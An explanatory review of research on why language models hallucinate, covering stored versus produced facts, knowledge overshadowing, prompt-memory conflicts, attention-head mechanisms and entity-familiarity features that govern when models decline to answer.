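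*Refusal tuning* fine-tunes a model to decline questions that it would get wrong. The researchers trained one version of LLaMA to refuse 1,000 prompts that had led to unassociated hallucinations, and another to refuse 1,000 that had led to associated ones. Both versions also trained on 1,000 correct answers, which they were meant to keep giving. The first version refused 82% of new prompts that had led to unassociated hallucinations, while the second refused only 33% of new prompts that had led to associated ones.

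The first version also refused 28% of the prompts that had led to associated hallucinations and 29.5% of those that the original model had answered correctly, so it was no more likely to refuse when the original model would have said "Chicago" than when it would have been right. Training on unassociated hallucinations made the model refuse more often in general but didn't help it distinguish associated hallucinations from correct answers.

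### Facts that the model has stored but does not produce

A model can also get a fact wrong even when it has stored it. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) pair each correct answer with each plausible wrong one, and measure knowledge of a fact as the share of pairs in which the correct answer scores higher. They define plausible answers as having the same type as the correct one, so a city is only compared with other cities. The measure therefore tests whether a model can choose the right specific once the schema is settled. In practice, they sampled 1,000 answers from the model to get the candidates, so a few have a slightly different type.

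The scores can come from the model's output probabilities or from a probe on its internal states. If the probe ranks the answers better than any score based on the outputs, the model has *hidden knowledge*. One of the questions was which company produces the Volvo B58. It is a bus made by Volvo, but BMW makes an engine that is also called B58. Gemma 2 9B scored the candidates as follows:

| Answer | Correct? | Probability of generating it | Probe score |
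|---|---|---|---|
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.024 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | 0.002 |
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.465 |

Pairing each of the two correct answers with each of the four wrong ones gives eight pairs. The output probabilities rank three of them correctly, and the probe ranks all eight correctly. So the model would usually answer "BMW", a right-schema error, even though its states contain enough information to reject it.

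Across about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, the probe measured on average 40% more knowledge than the best output-based score did. The gap was 57% for Gemma but only 14% for Llama 3 8B. In 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts. Choosing the sampled answer with the highest probe score raised accuracy only from 21.2% to 23.7%, but accuracy would have reached 32.0% if the reference answer had always been among the candidates. A method that only chooses among a model's own answers therefore can't recover much of this knowledge.

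*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* finds a similar gap in much larger models without looking at their internal states. It counts a fact as stored if the model can usually supply it after reading the Wikipedia text that leads up to it, with the answer left out. It counts a fact as known only if the model usually gets all four questions about it right, including two reversed questions that ask for the subject instead of the object. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 stored nearly all the facts but could not recall 25–33% of them without reasoning first. Some of this gap comes from the definitions, since the test for knowing a fact is much stricter than the test for storing it. But models that did worse on the reversed questions than on the direct ones showed no such difference in multiple-choice form, where the wrong options had the same type as the right one. Apparently they could recognize the right entity among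 the options even when they could not produce it themselves.

Reasoning before answering recovered 40–65% of the facts that models had stored but could not produce directly. But it can also introduce errors. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) found in *Thinking to Recall* that a model is more likely to answer incorrectly if it invents facts while reasoning. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning can improve how models use reasoning to recall facts.

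Other experiments start from questions that a model normally gets right. In *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024) asked three models (7 to 9 billion parameters) each question six times. They assumed that a model lacked the fact if all six answers were wrong. When all six were right, they changed the text before the question and asked again. The models then got 4–24% of these known facts wrong, depending on the model, the questions and the new text.

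Putting false answers to other questions in the prompt produced the highest rates, but even an instruction to be truthful could cause errors. With such an instruction, Mistral placed the Java Trench in the Pacific instead of the Indian Ocean, and Llama named the Arctic fox instead of the polar bear as Greenland's national animal. Both are right-schema errors. Gemma, asked for a solid figure with five faces, changed its answer from "pentahedron" to "pentagon", a flat figure and so arguably the wrong category.

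Simhi and colleagues then added another instruction, to be factual "regardless of any issues in the text". This corrected 9–51% of the errors on known facts, but at most 3.2% of those where the model seemed to lack the fact. The difference is partly due to how the questions were selected, because the model had already answered the known ones correctly six times under another prompt. Six wrong answers also don't prove that a fact is missing. In *Inside-Out*, models ranked some correct answers first internally but never produced them in 1,000 attempts.

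In *HACK*, a later study, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) changed the model's internal states instead of the prompt. They added the average difference between states from correct and wrong answers, which contains no information about the particular question. On one of the two question sets, this corrected 13–21% of the errors on known facts and 5–7% of the other errors. The models also differed in which known facts they got wrong, even on questions that both models in a pair could answer. This suggests that such errors depend on the model as well as the question.

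### Early and late failures

A model can store a fact and still fail to recall it. *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Model Non-Factual Hallucinations* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes failures at two of the steps in the three-step account. In an *enrichment hallucination*, the early and middle MLP layers don't add the correct answer to the subject's state. In an *extraction hallucination*, these layers add the answer, but attention in the later layers doesn't select it.

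To separate the two, they converted the MLP outputs at the subject's last token into scores for the whole vocabulary. If the correct answer ranked in the top 1% in at least one layer, they counted the error as an extraction hallucination.

| Model | Accuracy | Enrichment share of errors | Extraction share of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 49.7% | 22.1% | 77.9% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 24.8% | 30.2% | 69.8% |
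| GPT-J | 26.6% | 67.3% | 32.7% |

The top 1% threshold is easy to meet. In Llama 2, an answer only has to rank 320th or better among 32,000 tokens, and it can do so at any of the model's 32 layers. A common answer such as "London" might meet the threshold for many subjects even if the model has stored nothing specific about them. The extraction shares may therefore be too high.

Yu and colleagues also tested the distinction causally. They added random noise to the subject and kept the cases where this made the model prefer the correct answer to its original wrong one. Then they swapped individual internal states between the runs with and without noise. The early MLP layers at the subject had the largest effect for enrichment hallucinations, and the late attention layers at the final position had the largest effect for extraction hallucinations. This supports the view that the two types arise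 in different parts of the model. But noise can also make the model prefer the correct answer by weakening the wrong association, without restoring any missing knowledge.

In both types of hallucination, the subject was more strongly associated with the wrong answer than with the correct one, judging by the similarity of their input representations. The averages were 1.69 for the wrong answer and 1.17 for the correct one in extraction hallucinations, and 0.81 and 0.47 in enrichment hallucinations. Noise also changed the model's preference more easily in extraction hallucinations, perhaps because the correct answer was already available. The paper describes the model as less certain in enrichment hallucinations, but this contradicts the reported entropy, which is lower for them (4.54) than for extraction hallucinations (4.76).

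Extraction hallucinations may overlap considerably with associated ones, and enrichment hallucinations with unassociated ones, but the two classifications use different tests. Yu and colleagues check whether the correct answer was available at the subject, while Cheang and colleagues check whether the wrong answer depended on the subject. "Chicago" could depend strongly on Obama's name whether or not "Honolulu" was available there. This may be one reason why 78% of Llama 2's errors count as extraction hallucinations while only 16% of LLaMA-3's count as associated, though the models, questions and thresholds also differ.

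### Knowledge overshadowing

A common association can displace a rarer one even if the training data contain only true statements. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models*, call this *knowledge overshadowing*. If a prompt contains two conditions, A and B, then A overshadows B when

p(answer | A and B) ≈ p(answer | A)

The model answers as if part of the prompt weren't there. For example, when researchers asked the open model OLMo for outstanding female AI scientists, its list included Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, who are both men. By their count, OLMo's training data mentioned male AI scientists 431 times and female ones not at all.

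To control the imbalance, they fine-tuned models on invented facts in which one answer was much more common than another. For example, many events might take place in New York and only a few in Barcelona. They measured how often the model answered "New York" for a Barcelona event, and divided this by how often it correctly answered "New York" for a New York event. For questions about places, this ratio for Llama 2 7B rose from 51.2% when the common answer was 10 times as frequent to 74.4% when it was 100 times as frequent. For questions about dates, it rose from 45.7% to 70.5%. The models made these errors even though their training data included the rare facts.

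In a follow-up, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*, express the rate R as

R = α log(P / P₀)

where P is how many times more frequent the common fact is than the rare one, and α and P₀ are constants that they fit to the data. Each tenfold increase in P thus adds the same amount to R. They fit similar formulas for the size of the model and for the length of the prompt relative to the words that distinguish the rare fact. Formulas fitted to models trained on random sequences of tokens predicted the rates in fine-tuned models with an average relative error of 8.0%.

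The relationship can't continue indefinitely, since Llama 2 and Mistral already reached 100% on such random sequences at an imbalance of 100 to 1. The effect of model size also looks uneven. In the 2024 experiments, the average rate on random sequences stayed between 77.3% and 78.7% for the four Pythia models with 160 million to 1.4 billion parameters, but rose to 82.1% for the largest, which has 2.8 billion.

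The follow-up also proposes a remedy, which compares the model's predictions with and without the overshadowed word:

new score = log p(answer | full prompt) − log p(answer | prompt without the word)

Suppose a model is asked for a famous African machine learning researcher and assigns a probability of 40% to Bengio, who is Canadian, and 5% to an African researcher. Without the word "African", the probabilities become 50% and 0.5% (all four numbers are invented). Bengio's new score is the natural logarithm of 40/50, about −0.2, and the African researcher's is the natural logarithm of 5/0.5, about 2.3, so the correct answer scores higher. On its developers' own test of overshadowing, the method raised accuracy from 20.8% to 46.8% for Llama 2 and from 21.6% to 49.5% for Mistral. The method can help only if the overshadowed word still affects the model's predictions.

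*Pierce the Mists, Greet the Sky* (2025) offers some evidence about how overshadowing happens inside the model. It followed attention heads during training and found that, as overshadowing receded, some heads began to attend strongly to the words that distinguish the two facts. Some of these heads stopped doing so when overshadowing increased. Removing less important connections between the model's components increased attention to those words and restored the correct answer. This resembles the plateau in the invented biographies, where the model could not learn about individuals until it attended to their names.

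Overshadowing can produce either associated or unassociated hallucinations. If the rest of the prompt overshadows the subject, blocking attention to the subject should change little, and the error would count as unassociated. But if Obama's strong association with Chicago overshadows the words "was born in", the error depends on the subject and would count as associated.

A misleading association can also lead to an answer in the wrong category. Asked who wrote a paper called *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures*, DeepSeek-V3 included Kaplan, who wrote a better-known paper on scaling laws. That is a right-schema error, because Kaplan is an author. But a model that named Kim Jong Un as a famous singer in North Korea missed the category, which the word "singer" in the question had set.

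### Does the cause affect the category?

None of these studies sorts wrong answers by both their cause and their category. Cheang and colleagues, for instance, classified answers only as correct or incorrect, then measured how much each answer depended on the subject. The overshadowing experiments with places counted an error only if the model gave the common place instead of the rare one, so every counted error had the right category.

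The closest evidence comes from Yu and colleagues, who describe the wrong answers in enrichment hallucinations as "often nonsensical". That would suggest that a model is more likely to give an answer of the wrong kind when it has stored little about the subject. But they didn't count the nonsensical answers, and they considered only predictions that begin with a capital letter, which excludes some answers of the wrong kind.

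Additive recall, however, suggests that if the wording of the relation supplies the category, a model that knows nothing about Brenda Johnston should still name a city. A misleading association might be more likely to change the category, because a well-known name also promotes words such as "Democrat". Researchers could test this on the existing data by checking, for each associated and unassociated hallucination, whether the model gave a person's name when asked for a father and a date when asked for a birthday.

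## When the prompt and the model's memory name different entities

A *knowledge conflict* is a case in which the prompt and the model's stored knowledge support different answers. When a model gives "Kraków" as Marie Curie's birthplace, researchers have to infer where the wrong city came from, unless they put it in the prompt themselves. If both answers are cities, they differ only in the entity, so researchers can trace two known candidates through the model and see what determines which one it gives.

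### Swapping one entity for another

Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021) introduced *entity substitution*, the standard way to create such conflicts, in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*. In one example, the question is whom the United States fought in the First World War, and the passage says that it declared war on Germany in April 1917. They replaced "Germany" with "Taiwan" in the passage. A model that then answers "Taiwan" has followed the passage, one that answers "Germany" has followed its memory, and one that answers "Japan" has followed neither. Their model answered "Germany", which is true but not supported by the altered passage, so whether it is a mistake depends on the task.

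They applied the method to a large set of questions as follows:

1. Select questions whose answer is a person, date, number, organisation or place.
2. Replace every mention of the answer in the passage with the answer to some other question, either of the same type or of a different type.
3. Keep only the questions that the model answered correctly with the original passage.
4. Count how often the model now gives the original answer, the substitute or something else.

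The *memorization ratio* is the number of original answers divided by the total number of original and substitute answers. If a model gives the original answer "Germany" 20 times, the substitute "Taiwan" 50 times and something else 30 times, the ratio is 20/70, or about 29%.

For same-type replacements, the ratio was 29.5% on questions that the model, a version of T5, had seen in training, and 1.5% on new questions whose answers did not occur in the training data. On questions seen in training, the ratio also rose with model size, from under 15% for the smallest T5 to at least 50% for the largest, which has 11 billion parameters.

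The effect of a different-type replacement depended on the type of the original answer. When a name replaced a date or number in a familiar question, the ratio was at least 83%, so the model mostly ignored the passage. When the original answer was itself a name, the model was more likely to copy the substitute, even though it was the wrong type. The first result could mean that the model checks whether a candidate fits the question before copying it, but it may also have been reacting to garbled text. Human raters found only 16% of the different-type passages fluent, compared with 84% of the same-type ones.

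A substitute answer of the "same type" as the original can also belong to a different category. *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022) gives the example of a question about which team the Lions played on Thanksgiving, where the substitute answer was "Heartbreak Hotel".

Longpre and colleagues examined 40 answers that matched neither candidate after a same-type replacement. In 47.5% of them, the model produced something that was not in the passage, and in 17.5% it picked an unrelated part of the passage. For a question about how many farmers there are in the US, the substitute was "1000 sq metres". The model made a right-schema error that matched neither candidate, answering "757,900", which was the passage's figure for agricultural workers.

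Adding substituted passages to the training data cut the ratio on training questions from 29.5% to 2.6%. Training this way makes a model more faithful to its source, and presumably also more likely to repeat false information from it.

### Models of 2025 and 2026

Later experiments often found the opposite of Longpre and colleagues' result. In summarising the dispute, *Tug-of-War Between Knowledge* (2024) reports that models given several good passages relied almost entirely on them, and that one group argued models had resisted substituted passages because the passages were incoherent.

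Recent models follow a plain false statement in the prompt nearly every time. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, put a single false sentence before each of 450 questions, such as one naming the wrong director of a film. The false answer always came from the same Wikidata property as the true one, so the two were matched more closely than they would be by the five broad types. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the false answer 99.1% of the time, GPT-5.5 98.4% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 97.6%. If the model had first answered the question without the sentence, the figures for Claude and GPT-5.5 fell to about 85%. When the prompt told the models to use their own knowledge, they followed the sentence 6–71% of the time, depending on the model.

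Many of these questions were obscure, and a model that never learned who directed a film has no stored answer that conflicts with the false one. After giving its own answer, Llama 4 Maverick followed the false sentence for 84.6% of the least popular subjects but only 53.8% of the most popular.

Lai and Huang (2026), in *FutureBench*, separated these cases better by asking each question without a passage first. They also compared events from before the models' training data ended with events from afterwards. Their neutral prompt let the model use both the passage and its own knowledge. Their "Verify" prompt told it to check the passage's reliability, then either answer from the passage or abstain. The table shows how often each model adopted the false answer:

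| Model | Earlier events, neutral | Earlier events, Verify | Later events, neutral | Later events, Verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 42.7% | 74.8% | 92.0% | 91.2% |
| o4-mini | 33.9% | 87.0% | 80.5% | 94.2% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 82.1% | 91.6% | 94.1% | 94.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 79.9% | 86.8% | 93.4% | 89.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 80.8% | 86.8% | 88.8% | 76.9% |

For earlier events, asking the models to check the passage made them all more likely to repeat its false answer. For example, two members of Congress tried to form the America First Caucus in 2021. o4-mini named it correctly even when the passage called it the Freedom First Caucus, but gave the false name under the Verify prompt. This was probably because the prompt also gave the passage priority. In a separate test on later events, giving the passage priority without asking for a check also raised adoption of false answers, and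 adding the check then lowered it. A prompt that warned of misleading passages and gave priority to the model's knowledge restored 82.5–98.9% of the correct answers that Verify had displaced.

These passages are less controlled than ones made by swapping an entity. Another model wrote 96.8% of the false passages from scratch around a plausible wrong answer, and only 0.9% used a swapped entity.

Small changes in wording can matter more than the choice of model. In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) tested 31 open models with prompts such as "The capital of Poland is London. Q: What is the capital of Poland? A:". Qwen3-14B never gave the true capital in this format. When the question was replaced with the unfinished sentence "Of course, the capital of Poland is", it favoured the true capital in 95% of cases. So I would not treat any of these percentages as a fixed property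 of a model.

### Attention heads that favour stored or copied answers

The prompt about Poland comes from *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models* (2023), in which Yu, Merullo and Pavlick looked for attention heads that affect whether the model answers "Warsaw" or "London". They used direct logit attribution to measure how much each head contributes to each city's logit. A *memory head* consistently contributes more to the stored answer, and an *in-context head* consistently contributes more to the answer in the prompt. Subject and relation heads are instead classified by where in the prompt their contribution comes from.

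To test whether these heads matter, they multiplied a head's output by a constant. Suppose that, leaving out one memory head, "Warsaw" has a logit of 3 and "London" 4, and that the head adds 2.5 to "Warsaw" and 0.5 to "London" (all invented numbers). If only these two answers are possible, then:

- With the head unchanged, "Warsaw" leads by 1 and has a probability of 73%.
- With the head switched off, "London" leads by 1 and "Warsaw" has 27%.
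- With the head multiplied by −0.7, "London" leads by 2.4 and "Warsaw" has about 8%.

A factor of −0.7 worked best for the memory head in Pythia-1.4B. Across nearly 63,000 pairs of countries and false capitals, it raised the share of answers that followed the prompt from 26% to 86.2% and lowered the share that followed memory from 43% to 4%. This is a large effect for one head out of 384. But a negative factor makes the head suppress the stored answer instead of merely removing the head's contribution to it, so the result doesn't show that recall normally depends on this head alone.

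Pushing the model toward its stored answers was harder. Strengthening the memory head raised their share only from 43% to 50%. Yu and colleagues suggest that changing attention may not be enough, because the MLP layers also contribute to recall.

The memory head's weights mostly promote geographical words, so it probably helps to supply places and has no general role in promoting true answers. On a dataset with many kinds of fact, the same change led the model to give fewer stored answers, fewer copied answers and more answers that were neither.

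Fouilhé and colleagues confirmed that larger models tend to favour stored answers more. Yu and colleagues had also found that models give the stored answer more often for countries that appear frequently in training data. This pattern held in 17 of the 31 models but disappeared in some of the larger ones, including Qwen3-32B.

A more serious objection is that heads can change roles. *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* (Li, Chen and Tong, 2025) tested four heads in Gemma 2B. Switching off any one of them made the model more likely to give a false capital that appeared in a single sentence, but switching off two of the same heads made it less likely to give one that appeared in a coherent paragraph. Interventions also interfered with each other. With a coherent false paragraph, the true answer had a probability of 0.03. Switching off the best head raised this to 0.12 and switching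 off the best three raised it to 0.24, but switching off ten raised it only to 0.14.

Their own method selects attention heads that help across several kinds of conflict and runs the model twice. The first run records these heads' outputs, and the second adds scaled copies of those outputs. Using recorded outputs avoids relying on ones that earlier interventions have changed. The method worked better than the alternatives in most of their tests.

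### Copying against recall

Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Competition of Mechanisms*, describe a conflict as a contest between copying a word from the prompt and recalling a fact. Their prompts have the form "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by", which the model can complete with "Google" or "Apple". GPT-2 small chose the copied answer 96% of the time. By converting the model's internal states into logits, they traced how this happens:

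1. In the early layers, "Apple" is strongest at the subject, "iPhone", and "Google" is strongest at the position of the word "Google" itself.
2. Attention layers bring both to the final-token position, where both logits grow from layer to layer.
3. After about the fifth of the twelve layers, "Google" pulls clearly ahead, mainly because of a few heads that copy it.
4. Two late heads work against the copy. They also attend to the word "Google", but they lower its logit and do little to raise that of "Apple".

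Surprisingly, in the last step, the heads that favour the true answer do so mostly by suppressing the false one. When Ortu and colleagues multiplied these two heads' attention to "Google" by five, the share of true answers rose from 4% to 50%. A similar change to three heads in Pythia-6.9B raised the share from 30% to 50%.

They also found that models give the true answer more often when it and the substitute are similar words. For very similar pairs, Pythia-6.9B gave the true answer almost 45% of the time. So the outcome depends on which substitute researchers choose, even within the same category.

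Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, reproduced the main results in both models after removing many prompts for which GPT-2 had not learned the true answer. But in Llama 3.1 8B, similar interventions raised the share of true answers only from 15% to 22%. Which attention heads mattered also varied with the topic.

They also found a flaw in the evidence for the first step. Over half the prompts were about cars or computers, and the product's name often contains the answer, as in "Honda Aviator" or "Microsoft Office 2007". The true answer may seem to be stored at the subject only because it is written there. For topics such as films and celebrities, the true answer was not strong at the subject position.

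Much of GPT-2's copying depended on the prompt repeating the same sentence. When Dotsinski and colleagues replaced the second sentence with a question ("What company developed iPhone?"), the share of true answers rose from 5% to about 50% without any change to the model. When they also strengthened the two suppressing heads, copied answers fell from 2,171 to 175. But true answers rose only from 2,158 to 2,751, and the other 1,403 answers were neither copied nor true, so suppressing the wrong entity is evidently not enough to make a model produce the right one.

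### When a general pattern overrides the source

A model can also depart from a source because the source is unusual. In *Knowledge-Driven Hallucination in Large Language Models*, Kourani, Antonov and colleagues (2025) tested this with business processes. A sales order, for example, normally starts with a customer's inquiry and ends with a confirmation. They tested whether a language model given records with the steps in a different order would draw the recorded process or the usual one.

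The researchers took four processes (sales orders, bookings, complaints and internal audits) and made two unusual versions of each. One reversed the order of the steps, and the other kept the structure but shuffled the steps' names. Ten language models then had to produce a formal diagram of each version, once from a written description and once from a log of events. The prompt listed the permitted names, so the test concerned only how the steps were arranged. The researchers compared each diagram with the standard, reversed and shuffled versions, and counted a reversion when an unusual input led to a diagram that most resembled the standard process.

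Ten models each produced diagrams for two unusual versions of each of four processes, making 80 diagrams from descriptions and 80 from logs. With the ordinary prompt, 27 of the diagrams from descriptions and 20 of those from logs were reversions. Telling the models to ignore background knowledge and rely on the input reduced these counts to 13 and 10. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best on standard descriptions, with an average similarity of 0.80 to the correct diagram, but scored 0.33 on reversed descriptions and 0.11 on shuffled ones.

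Some reversions are clear. Gemini 2.5 Pro's diagram of the reversed sales log scored 1.00 for similarity to the standard process and 0.11 for similarity to the reversed one, even with the stricter instruction. Others are doubtful, because only the highest of the three scores counts, even if it is low. Command R's diagram of the shuffled sales description scored 0.24 for the standard process, 0.17 for the reversed one and 0.05 for the shuffled one, which looks more like a poor diagram than a return to the standard process. Kourani and colleagues acknowledge that their measure is suited to comparing the three versions, not to judging whether a diagram is correct. The reversed and shuffled processes also make little practical sense, so the results may not apply to a real company with one unusual step.

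The effect can be much smaller in other tasks. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input Data?* (2026) had models write text from structured data on Czech and Slovak topics. Text based on counterfactual data scored only 0.05 points lower on a five-point scale than text based on true data, although the difference was three to four times as large with a different judge model. One possible reason is that models have seen many sales processes but know few local Czech facts, so they had less stored knowledge that could conflict with the data.

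The errors in the process study resemble right-schema errors because the output has the required form and uses permitted step names but arranges them wrongly. The cause is nearly the reverse of copying "Taiwan" from a passage. The correct information is in the prompt, but the model follows a common pattern instead, which is closer to knowledge overshadowing.

### Two candidates or none

Conflict experiments show that a model can have the correct entity available and still answer with another of the same category. The England and Oslo prompts that Hernandez and colleagues used also suggest this, because the true capital was often still recoverable from the model's state at "England".

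It is much less clear that the same mechanism operates when there is no source in the prompt. In GPT-2, the heads that copy "Google" and the heads that suppress it both attend to that word. A bare question about Curie's birthplace does not contain "Kraków", so such heads have nothing to copy or suppress. An associated hallucination, such as "Chicago" for Obama's birthplace, may involve a similar competition if the model has also stored "Honolulu". But both candidates would then come from memory, a case that none of these experiments tests.

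If the model knows nothing about a person, it may have no stored answer to compete with the prompt. In Lai and Huang's tests, GPT-5.1 could answer most questions about earlier events without a passage, but rarely those about later events. It adopted false answers less than half as often for the earlier events. The questions differ between the two groups, but the gap is what one would expect if a stored answer often stops the model from copying. Fouilhé and colleagues found a similar problem in small models, which almost never gave the true author of a book when the prompt named a false one. Even when the prompt didn't name a false author, GPT-2 and the Pythia models up to 2.8 billion parameters couldn't name the true one.

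Copying an entity from the prompt can produce wrong-schema errors as well as right-schema ones. In same-type experiments, the answer stays in the right category because the researchers chose a substitute from that category. When Longpre and colleagues replaced a person or place with something of another type, the model often copied that too, and its answer then had the wrong schema.

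## Why the model answers instead of saying it does not know

A model that gives Kraków as Marie Curie's birthplace makes two mistakes. Its best guess is the wrong city, and it states that guess instead of saying that it doesn't know. Missing facts, misleading associations and false statements in the prompt help explain the wrong guess, but not why the model states it, since a model with a bad guess can still decline to answer.

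Suppose two models face the same 1,000 questions about birthplaces, and each has the wrong city as its best guess for 400 of them. The first model always answers, so it makes 400 right-schema errors. The second declines 300 of those 400 questions and makes only 100 errors, although it knows no more than the first. (It would probably also decline some of the 600 questions that it could have answered correctly.)

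Pretraining rewards the model for naming a city after "was born in the city of", so any tendency to say "I don't know" must come mostly from later training.

### What models do when they run out of facts

In *From Loops to Oops*, Ivgi, Yoran and colleagues (2024) asked models for more facts than exist. One prompt introduced a list of 25 colours in the Olympic rings, which have only five. After the fifth colour, a model might repeat an earlier one, fall into a repetitive pattern of phrases, or add a new colour such as purple, which would be a right-schema error. The researchers call these *fallback behaviours*.

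The fallback depended on how capable the model was. The Pythia models share training data and differ in size. The smaller ones mostly repeated themselves, while the larger ones gave more correct answers but also invented more answers. Longer pretraining had the same effect as larger size, and so did instruction tuning in most of the models. Choosing words at random in proportion to their probability, instead of always taking the most likely one, made models repeat themselves less but invent more.

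Other prompts had no correct answers, such as a list of 25 manga by Haru Tanemura, an artist who doesn't exist. The Pythia models never declined. Invented answers rose from about 15% in models with under a billion parameters to over 30% in larger ones. A more capable model can therefore produce a plausible title that a reader has to look up, instead of failing obviously. These prompts strongly encourage an answer, though, and the Pythia models weren't trained to decline. One of the chat models, Llama 3 70B, more often stopped early or changed the subject.

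### Features for known and unknown entities

To decline at the right moments, a model needs some indication of what it doesn't know. One possible clue is whether it recognises the name in the question. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, searched for sparse autoencoder features that respond to this, mainly in the version of Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters:

1. Take basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata, and prompt the model for several attributes of each, such as a film's director.
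2. Label an entity *known* if the model gets at least two attributes right and *unknown* if it gets them all wrong. Discard the others.
3. Record which features are active at the last token of each entity's name.
4. For each feature, subtract the share of unknown entities that activate it from the share of known entities that do. This difference is its *separation score* for known entities, and the reverse subtraction gives its score for unknown ones.
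5. Find each feature's lowest score across the four types of entity, and choose the feature whose lowest score is highest.

For example, if a feature is active for 80% of known players and 10% of unknown ones, its separation score for players is 0.7. If its score for songs is only 0.2, the last step uses the lower score, so the procedure favours features that work for every type of entity. The best features were in the middle layers. One responded to "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men", and another to altered names such as "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men".

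These labels apply to an entity as a whole, so a player counts as known if the model gets two attributes right, even if it gets the birthplace wrong.

Ferrando and colleagues then *steered* the chat version of the model by adding a multiple of a feature's direction to its internal states. On 100 questions about unknown entities, steering with the unknown-entity feature made the model decline almost every time. Removing that direction from the model's weights made it decline much less often. Steering with the known-entity feature had only a slight effect overall, but it led the model to invent an answer about Wilson Brown, a non-existent player it had previously declined to discuss. Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B showed similar but weaker effects.

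The features came from the base model, which had no chat training. This suggests that the model already had a signal of familiarity, and that chat training connected it to declining to answer.

The same features also affect recall. Some attention heads that extract attributes attend less to unknown names than to known ones. Steering with the unknown-entity feature reduced this attention even when the name was known, and steering with the known-entity feature increased it. So the reason the model guesses badly and the reason it states the guess may not be fully separate. If the model treats a familiar name as unfamiliar, it could be more likely to decline and also use less of what it has stored about the subject.

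### The default refusal in Claude 3.5 Haiku

A few months later, Lindsey and colleagues found a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers, describes refusal as the model's default behaviour. Roughly, it works as follows:

1. The chat format activates a group of "can't answer" features, whatever the question is.
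2. An unfamiliar name activates "unknown name" features, which strengthen the "can't answer" features.
3. A subject that the model recognises activates "known entity" and "known answer" features, which suppress both of the other groups and allow an answer.

The unfamiliar name Michael Batkin doesn't activate the third group strongly enough, so the "can't answer" features outweigh the "say a sport" pathway. When Lindsey and colleagues strengthened the "known answer" features, Haiku named a seemingly random sport, sometimes chess. Weakening these features for Michael Jordan sometimes made Haiku answer with a word like "Hypothetical" instead of "Basketball".

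This account is incomplete. Activating the "unknown name" features did not make Haiku decline the question about Jordan. The interventions that did work also had to be quite strong compared with the features' activity on the original prompts.

The mechanism can also allow errors that occur naturally. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Haiku named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks". Karpathy did not write this well-known paper, so the answer is a right-schema error. When asked the same about Josh Batson, one of the study's researchers, Haiku responded that it could not confidently name one.

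Some of the "known entity" and "known answer" features were active for Karpathy, though more weakly than for Jordan, and none of the "known answer" features were active for Batson. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed these features strongly enough in the Karpathy prompt, Haiku declined. Recognising Karpathy's name seems to have been enough to hold back the default refusal, even though the model couldn't recall a paper he had written.

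Anthropic explains such misfires as cases where Claude recognises a name but has no other information about the person. That doesn't quite fit this example, because Haiku chose a famous paper from Karpathy's field and so had probably stored something about his work. It lacked, or failed to retrieve, the fact needed to answer the question. Recognising a name is a poor test of whether a model has a particular fact, since it may have learned a person's profession but not their birthplace.

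### Does the model normally use these features?

Steering shows that a feature can change a model's behaviour, but not that it normally does. Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, tested whether the two features from Gemma 2 2B normally do. They first reproduced the original effect. On 400 questions about unknown entities, steering with the unknown-entity feature raised the share the model declined to answer from 33% to 79%.

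That steering pushed the feature far above the values it takes on ordinary text. When Che and Li set it at the entity's last token to a high but natural value, the model declined only 1.5 percentage points more often, which is within the margin of error. Setting it at the same token to the extreme value reached by steering raised refusals by 12 points. (The original steering also changed later tokens, which may account for the rest of the 46-point increase.)

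"Right Schema, Wrong Specifics: A Failure Pattern in Language Models" tested the known-entity feature with different names for the same thing. The model's accuracy was 11.2 points higher when the question used an entity's common name, such as "Battlefield Play4Free", instead of a rare alias, such as "BFP4F". Copying the model's entire state at the name from one prompt to the other recovered nearly all of this difference, but copying only the value of the known-entity feature recovered none.

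This weakens the claim that these two features decide whether the model answers, but familiarity could still matter if the model represents it more broadly. Che and Li also tested a direction defined as the average difference between the model's states for known and unknown entities. In Llama 3.1 8B, giving known entities the values of unknown ones along this direction reproduced 89% of the natural difference in how often the model declined. Giving unknown entities the values of known ones removed only 7% of the difference, possibly because other parts of the model carry the same information and compensate for the change. Gemma showed the opposite pattern, with the first change reproducing 27% of the difference and the second removing 61%.

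*Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (2026) reports that steering a newer model, Gemma-4-12B, along a graded familiarity direction could make it decline every question about well-known athletes, or decline none about unknown and invented ones. Without steering, the well-known athletes it declined to discuss were mostly those with lower familiarity in its internal states. A separate direction in later layers suppressed refusals without changing familiarity, so recognising a name and declining to answer appear to be different steps.

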